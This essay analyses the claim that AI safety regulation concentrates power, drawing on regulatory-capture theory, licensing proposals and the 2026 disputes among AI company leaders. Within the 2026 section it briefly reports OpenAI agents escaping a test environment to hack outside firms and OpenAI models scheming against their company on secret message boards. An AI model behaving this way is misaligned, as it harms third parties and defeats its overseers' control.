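# The Argument That AI Safety Regulation Concentrates Power

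## The claim, its advocates and the policies it opposes

Advocates of the argument that AI safety regulation concentrates power believe that rules meant to prevent catastrophes would do more to determine who controls AI than to make it safe. They argue that if developers need official permission to build or release powerful models, and the public can use those models only through a company's service, then a few companies and the governments that supervise them will control a technology that nobody else can match or check. Most advocates conclude that distributing AI widely is safer, and many would have governments punish harmful uses of AI instead of restricting who may develop it.

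The argument combines three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others. The first, about competition, is that safety rules protect incumbents (firms already established in a market) because complying takes time and money, which incumbents can spare more easily than new entrants. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. The second, about access, is that whoever holds the full version of a powerful model gains power over everyone who has only a restricted version or none. This could be true without any regulation, since a company can choose to keep its model to itself. The third, about enforcement, is that if a state decides who may train AI, and monitors chips and data centres to enforce its decisions, it acquires powers that it could use for surveillance or to benefit whoever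 governs.

Market concentration differs from concentration of political power, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Economists measure market concentration by the largest firms' share of sales. Concentration of power here means that a few people or bodies can direct AI and others cannot effectively check them. Four firms may make all the sales in a market while courts, legislators and customers who can switch still restrain each of them. A licensing board has no market share, yet it could decide which developers may operate.

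### Open and closed models, licences and thresholds

An AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Many writers call open-weight models "open source", although developers often publish the weights without the training data or code.

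Someone who has the weights can retrain the model for a new purpose, remove its safeguards, and run it without the developer watching. The developer cannot take the weights back. Supporters of open weights value this independence, while others fear it will lead to misuse.

Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Registration only requires the developer to tell the government what it is doing. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which such duties begin. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The figure that recurs in the debate is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred million billion billion steps.

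In November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* illustrated how critics saw these policies by imagining that the hammer had just been invented and worried people wanted every buyer to have a licence. The critics would instead let anyone buy a hammer, make assault a crime and pay for police. The analogy holds only if police and courts can deal afterwards with the worst harm a person could do with the tool. Supporters of licensing doubt that this is true of frontier models, the models at or near the highest capability of their time.

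### Altman's testimony and "Frontier AI Regulation"

Two events in 2023 set off the dispute. One was a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, as did an IBM executive and the AI critic Gary Marcus (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", Cheddar reported. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was more tentative. In it he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, along with testing before release and some way of applying licensing worldwide.

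The proposal drew suspicion because it came from OpenAI, which had the best-known AI product in the world. Altman said in his statement that the company shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft, in part to protect its intellectual property. A licence requirement for frontier models would have bound OpenAI, but it would also have been an obstacle to any later rival. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in the rule, though this does not prove that it proposed the rule for that reason.

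In July a group of 24 researchers made the detailed case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They came from universities and policy institutes, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper addressed general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The researchers did not think any model at the time had such capabilities.

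Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules made only after harm appears may come too late, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do and users keep finding new abilities after release. They also argued that safeguards are unreliable, because users find prompts that get round them, and that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. They gave the example of LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta offered only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover development as well as release, because a thief can take a model before its launch.

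The paper proposed three building blocks:

- safety standards, which experts, companies and civil society would write together, and which would include risk assessments, outside testing, release conditions that match the assessed risk, and monitoring after release;
- registration and reporting, so that regulators know what developers are building, with protection for whistleblowers;
- mechanisms to make developers comply, ranging from voluntary certification, through an authority with the power to fine, to licences for releasing a frontier model and possibly for training one.

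Anderljung and colleagues compared a release licence to the approval of new drugs, and a training licence to the special certificate that the United States requires for experimental aircraft. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They also warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively. The paper did not call for immediate licensing, though critics have often attacked it as if it did.

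An appendix discussed which models the rules should cover and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. A threshold like this is simple, and developers know before training whether a model will exceed it. Anyone who can pay for that much computation can probably pay for compliance too. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so over the years more and more dangerous models could fall below a fixed threshold.

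Another weakness matters more for open weights. Someone could download a model trained to just below the threshold and keep training it until the total passed the threshold. As a possible remedy, Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less computation, which for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP means models from about 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. A rule aimed at a handful of very large developers would then also cover considerably smaller developers that publish their weights.

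The paper called open release an important public good, but also called it prudent to withhold potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that release was safe. The proposed rules would add no limits on releasing a model if an assessment found that it was very unlikely to pose severe risks, even after later modification. A model that became dangerous once someone removed its safeguards would not pass, even if it behaved safely when released.

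Anderljung and colleagues also foresaw most of the objection. Their list of possible unintended consequences includes the centralisation of power in licensed companies, the abuse of the new powers by narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes, and the capture of regulators who depend on industry for expertise. They suggested countering the dangers from companies with subsidies for smaller developers, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and advice from academia and civil society. They mostly asked questions about abuse by governments, such as where the authority should sit and what checks it needs. Both sides accepted from the start that safety regulation could concentrate power. They disagreed about how likely that was, whether good design could prevent it, and how it compared with the danger of leaving frontier models unregulated.

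### The advocates

Open-source developers and researchers were among the first to object. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, began a critical review of the paper that grew into an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard (2023) made all three claims: that licensing would entrench incumbents, that restricted access would split society into haves and have-nots, and that enforcement would require surveillance of ordinary computers. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, emphasized competition more. In autumn 2023, both accused large AI companies of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt open-source rivals.

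The best-known investors on this side are Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI. Both describe the push for safety rules as regulatory capture. People with Andreessen's views regard faster development and wide distribution as the best policy, so opponents often call them accelerationists, though many prefer to be called techno-optimists. Investors in AI start-ups have money at stake in this dispute, as OpenAI did in 2023.

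Among companies that release open weights, Meta has been the most prominent advocate. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented open release as a way to keep power out of a few companies' hands. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). Outside the industry, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warned that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones.

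These advocates disagree about whether AI is dangerous. LeCun, Ng and Andreessen have all dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Howard is unsure. He bases his case on the possibility that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and thinks that if progress stalls instead, licensing would be a mistake society could live with. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, within a few years, and counts bioterrorism and loss of human control among the risks. Advocates who see no serious danger can reject safety rules over almost any loss of competition, because they expect no benefit from the rules. Those who expect enormously powerful AI have the much harder task of showing that spreading it is less dangerous than restricting it.

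### Rival proposals in July and August 2026

Meanwhile, licensing lost its best-known supporter, Altman. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that would not slow companies down, and Fortune (2025) noted how far his position had shifted. In the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading companies took up the question again, with competing plans.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models before release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he based it on FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under federal oversight. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown,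 according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

Two developments then raised the stakes. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. The other development was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed at or near the level of the best American ones.

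Kimi K3 prompted talk in Washington of restricting open weights, and on 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and 21 other organisations replied with a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall the weights once they are released. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology with a few providers. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI.

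Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He said that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban, and that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would shield AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors. He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also doubted the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while a defence would take years.

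On 28 July Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for giving superintelligence to everyone, and on 10 August he made the case at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Also on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* placed Altman on both sides because OpenAI backed open weights, but its researchers had helped shape the pacing letter and Altman wanted government, not a single company, to make any decision to slow down.

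Both camps used the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. Altman saw it as a reason to allow more time, while Zuckerberg pointed out that Hugging Face had relied on openly available models to repair the damage. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was shifting the AI safety debate from whether anyone can control the systems to who holds power. It cited recent revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

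In mid-August the quarrel returned to regulatory capture. Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, and said that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, as measured by revenue or spending on training. Kahn reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Sacks called any AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Amodei had asked for mandatory testing, not licences, but passing a test would amount to getting a licence if failing it kept a model off the market. In his July statement, he did not specify what would happen to a model that failed.

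## The theory that safety rules protect established companies

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic draws on an economic theory about fifty years older than the dispute over AI. Many economists used to assume that governments regulate industries to protect the public. George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires regulation for itself, and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. He analysed regulation as a product that politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes and campaign resources.

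### Why an industry might want regulation

A government can force people to comply, which no company can do. According to Stigler, an industry may want to use this power to obtain a subsidy, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or to fix prices. He expected every industry with enough political influence to try to control entry. A subsidy is less attractive than it looks because it draws in new firms, and the existing ones have to share it with them unless the state limits entry.

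His examples came from industries that the US government regulated closely at the time. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had fallen steadily, even though the freight they carried grew and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

Stigler argued that voters tolerate such rules because a few firms gain a great deal while each voter loses too little to notice. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, but the oil companies had far more reason to study oil policy than any single household did. A politician who refused the companies would face their determined opposition and gain few votes in return.

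A licence requirement for frontier models would give the state control over entry, so on this theory the leading AI companies should want one. But the largest may not get their way. Small firms also have votes and political friends, and Stigler thought regulation gave them more influence than they would have in an open market. He noted that under the 1959 oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. An AI industry that captured its regulator in this way might get rules that favour dozens of mid-sized domestic developers rather than three or four large companies. A critique in ProMarket, a publication of the Chicago research centre named after Stigler, faults him for treating "the industry" as a single body, when businesses often fight each other over regulation. AI companies and their investors are also clearly fighting each other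 over it.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s, states with shorter railway journeys, where trucks competed most with trains, set tighter weight limits on trucks. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that long railway journeys are typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, which could also explain the pattern. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers, but conceded that those results were "not robust".

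Later events did not fit the theory well either. Within about a decade of the paper, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, and had adopted many environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that Stigler exaggerated when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", though they still consider his approach valuable. Economists who built on it, beginning with Sam Peltzman in 1976, assumed that regulators balance the demands of several groups and give no group everything it wants. Under this weaker version of the theory, capture is a constant risk, but how often it happens is left open.

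### Bootleggers and Baptists

Politicians who do an industry a favour still need a reason they can give to voters. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains where they find one. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. Some years earlier, he had worked for another agency reviewing proposed federal rules. He had expected companies to oppose the expensive rules, but some were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

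His theory takes its name from supporters of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking does harm. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they have no legal competitors on Sundays. Regulators are also content because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to administer.

Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists make the rule respectable, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on getting it passed. He also pointed out that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They want a ban on legal Sunday sales. They would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, though Baptists might, because the bootleggers would lose customers.

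Yandle's best example is a 1977 US clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States. The coal interests benefited because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the west. A limit on emissions would have let each plant find the cheapest way to meet it.

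Yandle used cases like this to compile a list of clues that bootleggers helped shape a rule. The rule may require a particular technology when it could have required a result. It may set stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, or contain a grandfather clause, which exempts companies that were in business before the rule took effect. These clues can be checked without knowing what anyone privately wanted, so they are more useful for judging a law than speculation about its supporters.

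### Andreessen's cartel

Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate to consider licensing, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI. His example was national Prohibition in the 1920s rather than Sunday closing laws. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and open source. He thought the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

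Confino (2023) reported in July, in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, that Andreessen had repeated the argument on a podcast. He described a barrier in which a company would need fleets of lawyers, former officials on its staff and long compliance checklists to be in the AI business at all. He thought open-source developers were as much a target as start-ups. His firm declined to say which big companies he meant.

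His evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to end the problem of banks so large that the government could not let them fail, yet those banks are now much larger. This does not show that the law made them grow, and some had already grown by buying failing rivals during the crisis.

The word "cartel" is also stronger than the argument supports. A cartel is a group of firms that have stopped competing with one another. Licensing could reduce the number of AI companies, but the rest might still compete fiercely on price and quality. Stigler wrote that industries that control entry often go on to ask the state to fix prices, because their members may otherwise undercut each other. Neither Altman's testimony nor the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation* included price controls. Andreessen could therefore be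 describing a small, protected group of competitors, which would be a serious harm but a lesser one than a cartel.

Andreessen goes further, suggesting that many of the Baptists are also bootleggers because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to warn about AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also applies Yandle's theory to AI, simply treats AI safety advocates as Baptists. This is closer to Yandle's meaning, because his bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, which removes competitors. A salaried researcher may have a career interest in people taking AI risk seriously, but does not gain sales when a start-up fails to get a licence.

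Andreessen would let large companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, protect neither, and put no regulatory barriers in the way of open source. He expects competition to spread AI to everyone, because a seller makes the most money from the largest possible market. He would deal with misuse through existing criminal law and by using AI for defence.

### A worked example of compliance costs

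The simplest reason a safety rule might favour large companies is that some costs of complying do not grow with the company. Writing a safety plan, hiring a testing team and paying an outside auditor may cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose the total is $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion a year, but 10% of revenue, and possibly the whole profit, for a firm that takes in $50 million.

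Now suppose the law exempts every firm with revenue below $500 million. The smallest firms pay nothing, and a firm just above that threshold pays 1%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the cost of any real law.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
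| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption removes the worst of the burden, but a firm just over the threshold still pays a hundred times as large a share of its sales as the giant does. The exemption also creates a sudden jump in costs, because a firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million in sales owes an extra $5 million. If it earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $25 million in sales to recover that cost. Some firms might stay small for a while or sell themselves to a larger company. Lawmakers could make the increase more gradual by phasing in the duties.

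The example also shows why a large company might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule keeps a rival from taking even 0.1% of the company's sales, it preserves $50 million of revenue at a cost of $5 million. But the company benefits only if the rule holds back rivals, which it won't do if every serious rival is exempt or can afford to comply.

Revenue may be the wrong measure for AI. A new developer can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. An exemption based only on revenue would free that developer from the safety rules, though its model might be as dangerous as any other. A compute threshold would cover it, and the burden would also look lighter relative to training costs, since $5 million in compliance costs is 10% of a $50 million training run but 0.5% of a $1 billion one. For well-funded start-ups, Anderljung and colleagues were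 probably right that whoever can train such a model can afford to comply. Their argument is weaker for a university or non-profit that relies on donated computing power and has no comparable budget for lawyers.

Rules can also burden developers through delay, which an exemption from fees would not prevent. If a developer has to wait six months for approval, a company with many products can live off the others, while a start-up with one product may run out of cash.

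### Academic versions of the argument

Scholars have made the case with less attention to which supporters of regulation are acting out of self-interest. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf published "AI safety and regulatory capture" in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. According to the summary in the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents, who can exploit it for economic or political advantage, and describes the harms and injustices that would follow.

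The mention of injustice goes beyond Stigler, who mainly tried to explain who gains from regulation. A captured safety rule could unfairly shut out a developer whose models are no more dangerous than those of established companies. It could also wrong the public, who would accept restrictions and higher prices in return for protection they did not get. Both would be unjust even if the rule did little damage to the economy as a whole.

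AI regulation may be unusually prone to capture, partly because the government knows much less about AI than the companies do. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, combines Stigler's theory with this problem. Regulators of a new technology often lack the expertise to write good rules, so they turn to industry specialists. Large technology companies are then likely to help shape the rules meant to restrain them. Procedural requirements make rules slow to correct, so early mistakes can last. Dickinson would mostly leave new technologies to general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract law, which does not single out an industry and gives lobbyists less to influence.

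General law has the same weakness as the hammer analogy, because courts mostly act after the harm is done, and no developer could pay the damages for an engineered virus. Anyone who rejects special rules for AI on Dickinson's grounds has to believe that such harms are very unlikely or that regulators could not prevent them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for the second of these beliefs in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement, so the state would have to monitor the data centres where training takes place. But training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models when they wrote, had cost less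 than $1 million to train, using fewer than 400 chips for two months. Governments would need ever more surveillance, and more international cooperation than they had ever managed, to keep limiting a given level of capability, and licensing would at best delay malicious developers by a few years.

They also thought that licensing would make AI more dangerous, because a handful of companies would supply everyone. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects may be unable to find a job anywhere. The few providers would influence what people consider acceptable to say and, through conversation, what they believe. Licensed companies would also have more power in later policy debates, where they could dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology.

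The two halves of this case are in some tension, because it is hard to see how a licence requirement that nobody can enforce could leave the market to a few firms. Both halves can be true if law-abiding start-ups and universities obey the rule while criminals and hostile states ignore it. The public would then lose competition and gain little safety. But a rule that most developers obey would still reduce the number of powerful models in circulation, and so reduce the chance that someone misuses one.

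The argument also depends heavily on how valuable a delay of a few years would be. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a short delay too small a benefit to justify extraordinary powers. People who fear engineered viruses may consider it very valuable if governments use the time to stockpile vaccines and improve detection, though without such preparation the delay would only postpone the danger.

### The exchange between Sacks and Amodei

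Sacks had been making the accusation for almost a year when he and Amodei argued in August 2026. On 14 October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Sacks said Anthropic was chiefly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

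The later quarrel began on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Sacks observed that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. Baker's claim is second-hand, so it is poor evidence for either side.

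Amodei's reply on 15 August was more useful because it addressed the theory. He said libertarians in Silicon Valley tend to see all regulation as slowing technology and ending in regulatory capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power that helps ordinary people. He thought both views were too simple and said the answer "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei also cited the courts as an institution that can spread power out. He wanted rules that would address the risks, restrain the frontier companies and leave room for open-weight models. He blamed AI's tendency to concentrate power on the economics of large-scale computing, not on regulation.

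Sacks expected any "DMV for AI" to create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints. He did not distinguish between well-designed and badly designed agencies, so he did not answer Amodei's main point. He could have answered it by arguing that agencies tend to come to serve the industry they regulate, however well they start, as Stigler's theory would suggest.

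Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, sided with Amodei. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though each must follow food safety rules and the big chains probably find that easier. The car industry is fairly concentrated, but regulation is not the main reason. Kahn also noted that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content. These examples refute the claim that regulation always destroys competition. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, where few companies can afford to compete even without rules. And a duty to label content is much lighter than a test that models must pass before release, so China's labelling rules only partly answer Sacks's worry about the race.

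Sacks's comparison with the DMV is less damaging than he intended. A DMV publishes its test and licenses everyone who passes, however many drivers are already on the road. The airline regulator in Stigler's account could keep out even a competent newcomer. An AI regulator that worked like a DMV might be slow and irritating without protecting established companies, while one that worked like the airline regulator would be close to what Andreessen fears.

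### What a company's motive can show

Much of this dispute is about motives, but a company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence against the rule, because a company can gain from a rule that the public also needs. Yandle himself pointed out that makers of approved drugs benefit when consumer groups press for a cautious approval process, since caution delays their competitors. Whether pharmacies should sell untested drugs is a separate question. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler for assuming, without showing, that private and public interests conflict. Andreessen accepts the point in principle. After sorting people into Baptists and bootleggers, he writes that impugning their motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

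If self-interest refuted an argument, it would refute his too, since he was investing in AI start-ups and sat on Meta's board when he wrote the essay. Companies can also profit from having no rules. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak AI regulation or none.

A motive does affect how much weight a company's claims deserve. If OpenAI would have gained from licensing whether or not frontier models were dangerous, then its support for licensing was little evidence that they were, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The motive is also a reason to read the rule closely, because a firm that expects to profit will try to shape the details. Yandle's clues are a good starting point for that reading.

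By that standard, the exemptions that Amodei describes are evidence against capture, because they treat small newcomers more gently than established companies, whereas a grandfather clause favors the established ones. But the exemptions protect a newcomer only until it reaches the frontier, which is when it would begin to threaten Anthropic. Amodei also supports a body like FINRA, and companies that pay for their own examiner and lend it their experts could influence what it tests for.

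The choice between prescribing methods and prescribing results is harder for AI than for power plants. Inspectors can measure the sulphur in smoke, but nobody can yet reliably measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Regulators may therefore have to require particular procedures, and the existing ones are largely those that the leading companies developed for themselves. Writing these procedures into law would resemble the scrubber requirement, even if everyone involved meant well. It could be especially hard on open-weight developers, because a requirement to monitor use and be able to shut off access would exclude open weights no matter how much their developer spent.

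## The argument that restricted access creates unequal power

If safety rules exclude open weights, the public can use powerful models only as a service. Jeremy Howard argued in a July 2023 essay that this would create a dangerous imbalance between the few people who hold a powerful model and the many who may only send it questions. Unlike the theory of regulatory capture, his argument does not depend on anyone lobbying for the rules or profiting from them. He thought the imbalance would arise even if officials were honest and companies meant well.

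### Howard's argument

Howard starts from a claim about the technology and ends with one about society:

1. A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen. It can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. A regulator that demands such a guarantee has to keep people away from the model itself. The company offers them a restricted service instead, as OpenAI did when it put ChatGPT in front of GPT-4.
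3. People with the full model have far more power than people with the service. They can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it for anything.
4. They can also use it to build the next model, so their lead grows.
5. Everyone else who wants money or power now tries to get the full model. Some steal the weights. Others seek senior positions in the companies that hold them or the government departments that make the decisions.
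6. A licensing board that decides who may build the technology becomes a prize too, since it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard expected such an imbalance to end in violence or subservience and thought it might be impossible to reverse. He called this future the Dislightenment. He believed the Enlightenment showed that societies do better when they trust ordinary people with education, votes and technology than when they rely on an elite to keep them safe.

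### How well the steps hold up

Howard is right that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, but a regulator does not need that guarantee. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to prevent severe harms, such as attacks with engineered viruses, and a developer may be able to remove a model's knowledge of one dangerous subject while leaving it good at others. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, call filtering hazardous material from training data one of the most durable defences available. According to the studies they cite, it is far harder to train a model on the material later if developers filtered it out from the start than if they added safeguards after training, and filtered models do just as well on unrelated tasks.

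Filtering has limits, because a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. It probably works better for virology than for hacking, since finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as ordinary programming. But for at least some dangers, filtering offers an alternative to both restricting access and releasing everything.

The gap in power between the full model and the service was clear in 2023, when companies let customers fine-tune (retrain for a particular purpose) only their older models. Access to fine-tuning has since widened, narrowing that gap. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most commercial providers now offer some fine-tuning, though customers still cannot inspect the weights or take them elsewhere.

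Weights are also of limited use without computers to run them on. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with the algorithm could become a frontier lab. Training turned out to take enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but cannot easily improve on it. Tse and colleagues point out that even running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power. Publishing weights therefore directly helps a rival company or a well-equipped university. Most households would still rent access, but they could choose among suppliers, and no single supplier could dictate the terms.

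Howard returned to self-improvement in June 2026, in a thread that Willison quoted. He argued that if the company with the best model thinks the world should slow AI self-improvement, it should bar its own staff from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. Howard would rather open self-improvement to everyone than slow it. His proposal would shrink the leader's advantage, but he was wrong to say that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. A rival a few months behind could use the model to catch up and overtake its maker.

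Howard's fear that a few will hold the full models is in tension with his belief that the models will leak. He noted that weights are easy to copy and that thieves can use blackmail and bribery. He also put the cost of training a model like GPT-4 at about $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. If that many organisations end up with full models, they may check one another. Howard could answer that the wrong people would have them, because rich firms, states and criminals would get access while law-abiding people of ordinary means would not. That would be unjust, but it would not be control by a few. The danger of control by a few has grown because costs have risen. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, which developers have to find with or without a licence.

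The more discretion a licensing board has, the more people would want to control it. A board that passed every qualified model, as a DMV passes drivers, would have few favours to give. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes something closer to what Howard feared, in which regulating bodies would sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download systems meant for learning, but users of more capable research systems would increasingly have to identify themselves. Nobody could download frontier systems. Vetted organisations would get access to them partly on the basis of "legitimate need", and the operator would record what they did. Whoever interprets "legitimate need" could decide which universities, companies and campaign groups may use the best AI.

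### Surveillance of chips and computers

A ban on unlicensed training works only if the state can find out who is training. Howard thought this would require watching ordinary people's computers. The graphics chips that train AI also run computer games, and in 2023 gamers had more of this computing power than AI developers. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet to train a model, as they had already done to simulate proteins in the Folding@home project.

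Howard quoted Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who had studied how chips could record what they were used for. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement would involve policing citizens' personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replied that control would not work without exhaustive enforcement, because if even one manufacturer left the monitoring out of its chips, everyone who wanted to train a powerful model in private would buy from it. Shavit co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and helped Howard strengthen his critique of it.

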